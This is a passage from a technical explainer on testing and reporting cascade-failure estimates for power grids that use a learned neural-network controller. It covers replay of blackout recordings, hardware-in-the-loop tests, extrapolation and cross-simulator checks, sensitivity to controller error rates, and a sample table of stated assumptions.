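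The modeler can check a neural solver's output against the power-flow equations in every state. If the imbalance at any bus exceeds a set limit, the program can discard the prediction and use a conventional solver for that step. A learned controller's action can't be checked this way because there is no similar equation for it. The check can't detect a mechanism missing from the model, since a state can satisfy the power-flow equations even when the model omits high-voltage trips.

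Without this check, a solver that understates a line's loading can hide the controller's errors, because the simulation never puts the controller in the unfamiliar state. The cascade estimate will then probably be too low.

### Checks that can prove an assumption wrong

A modeler can test the controller on real data by feeding it measurements from a disturbance that the grid survived, much as BPA feeds recordings into plant models. In Spain, unusual voltage variations began at 10:30 on the day of the blackout, which gives about two hours of recordings before the collapse. Replaying them could refute the claim that a voltage controller acts sensibly in such states, or refute an envelope if the controller took an action outside it. But like any test on recorded states, the replay is informative only until the controller acts differently from the equipment that was in service.

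In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real device receives signals from a real-time simulator and sends its commands back. This can show that assumptions about delay, input clipping, missing readings or the installed version of the network are wrong. In the microgrid tests by Damare and colleagues, for example, the network's actions arrived one step late, which a simulation with instant responses would have missed. The grid in such a test is still simulated, so a good result doesn't validate the physics of the grid model.

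A modeler can also fit a surrogate or a misbehavior curve without the most severe simulated states, then test it on those states. A random test set doesn't test extrapolation, because it contains the same mix of states as the fitting data. Suppose the modeler fits the earlier misbehavior curve, which rises from 0.01 at 120% loading to 1 at 200%, using only states up to 140%. At 150% the curve gives 0.38, or about 76 wrong actions in 200 independent cascades. If the network takes 130 wrong actions, the curve is wrong. If it takes 80, the result is consistent with the curve, but only ten percentage points beyond the fitting data, so it gives little support for using the curve at 190%.

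Running different representations of the controller on the same initial outages can expose other errors. If a run with the embedded network produces a larger loss than the envelope's upper bound under the same conditions, the envelope or the calculation is wrong. The paired runs described earlier can also show that a surrogate is inaccurate. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the runs use the same physical model and would share its errors.

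Repeating the comparison in a second simulator tests the interaction. These expected losses are invented:

| Controller model | Steady-state simulator | Dynamic simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 100 MW | 160 MW |
| Decision tree | 90 MW | 220 MW |

Using the tree instead of the network makes the estimate 10 MW too low in one simulator and 60 MW too high in the other. A correction that the modeler worked out in the first simulator would therefore have the wrong sign and size in the second.

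The last check is to vary the assumed behavior until the conclusion changes. In the earlier examples, a cascade that starts with one failure has an expected size of 2.5 if the controller works, 10 if it misbehaves and 5 if there is no controller. If it misbehaves throughout a share m of cascades, the expected size is

2.5(1 − m) + 10m = 2.5 + 7.5m.

The controller is better than none as long as m is below one-third. The modeler doesn't need to know m exactly, only whether it could plausibly be that high. But the limit depends on how harmful misbehavior is. If misbehavior raises λ to 0.95 instead of 0.9, the expected size of those cascades is 20, and the limit on m falls to 14%. This check can show that a conclusion isn't robust, but it can't show which value of m is true, and it covers only the assumptions the modeler thought to vary.

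### Reporting an estimate that nobody can validate

Bialek and colleagues recommend that researchers state which conclusions their results can support, which failure mechanisms they model, and how they sample operating conditions and initial outages. They also recommend stating whether the study provides a set of credible cascades or an estimate of their probability.

With a learned controller, the estimate also depends on assumptions about its behavior in states that nobody has tested. The modeler can put these in the same sentence as the number:

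A cascade of line overloads that starts with one failure has an expected size of at most 4 if the controller keeps its current weights, misbehaves in at most 20% of cascades, and raises λ to no more than 0.9 when it misbehaves. The model does not include generator trips on high voltage.

A table beside the statement can give the evidence for each assumption and the effect of an error. For this example, it might read:

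| Assumption | Evidence | Effect if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights stay the same | The operator's update schedule | The estimate applies to a controller no longer in service |
| Misbehavior in at most 20% of cascades | Simulated tests with up to three lines out | At 40%, the expected size is 5.5, worse than with no controller |
| λ of at most 0.9 during misbehavior | Two simulators, no field data | At 0.95, the expected size is 6 |
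| No high-voltage generator trips | None, and the Iberian blackout is a counterexample | Probably too low, by an unknown amount |

The modeler should report the last row rather than replace it with a margin added to the estimate, because the simulation provides no basis for choosing the margin's size. A reader who operates a grid with many wind and solar plants can then see that the estimate omits a cascade that could occur on their grid, and ask for a model that includes it.
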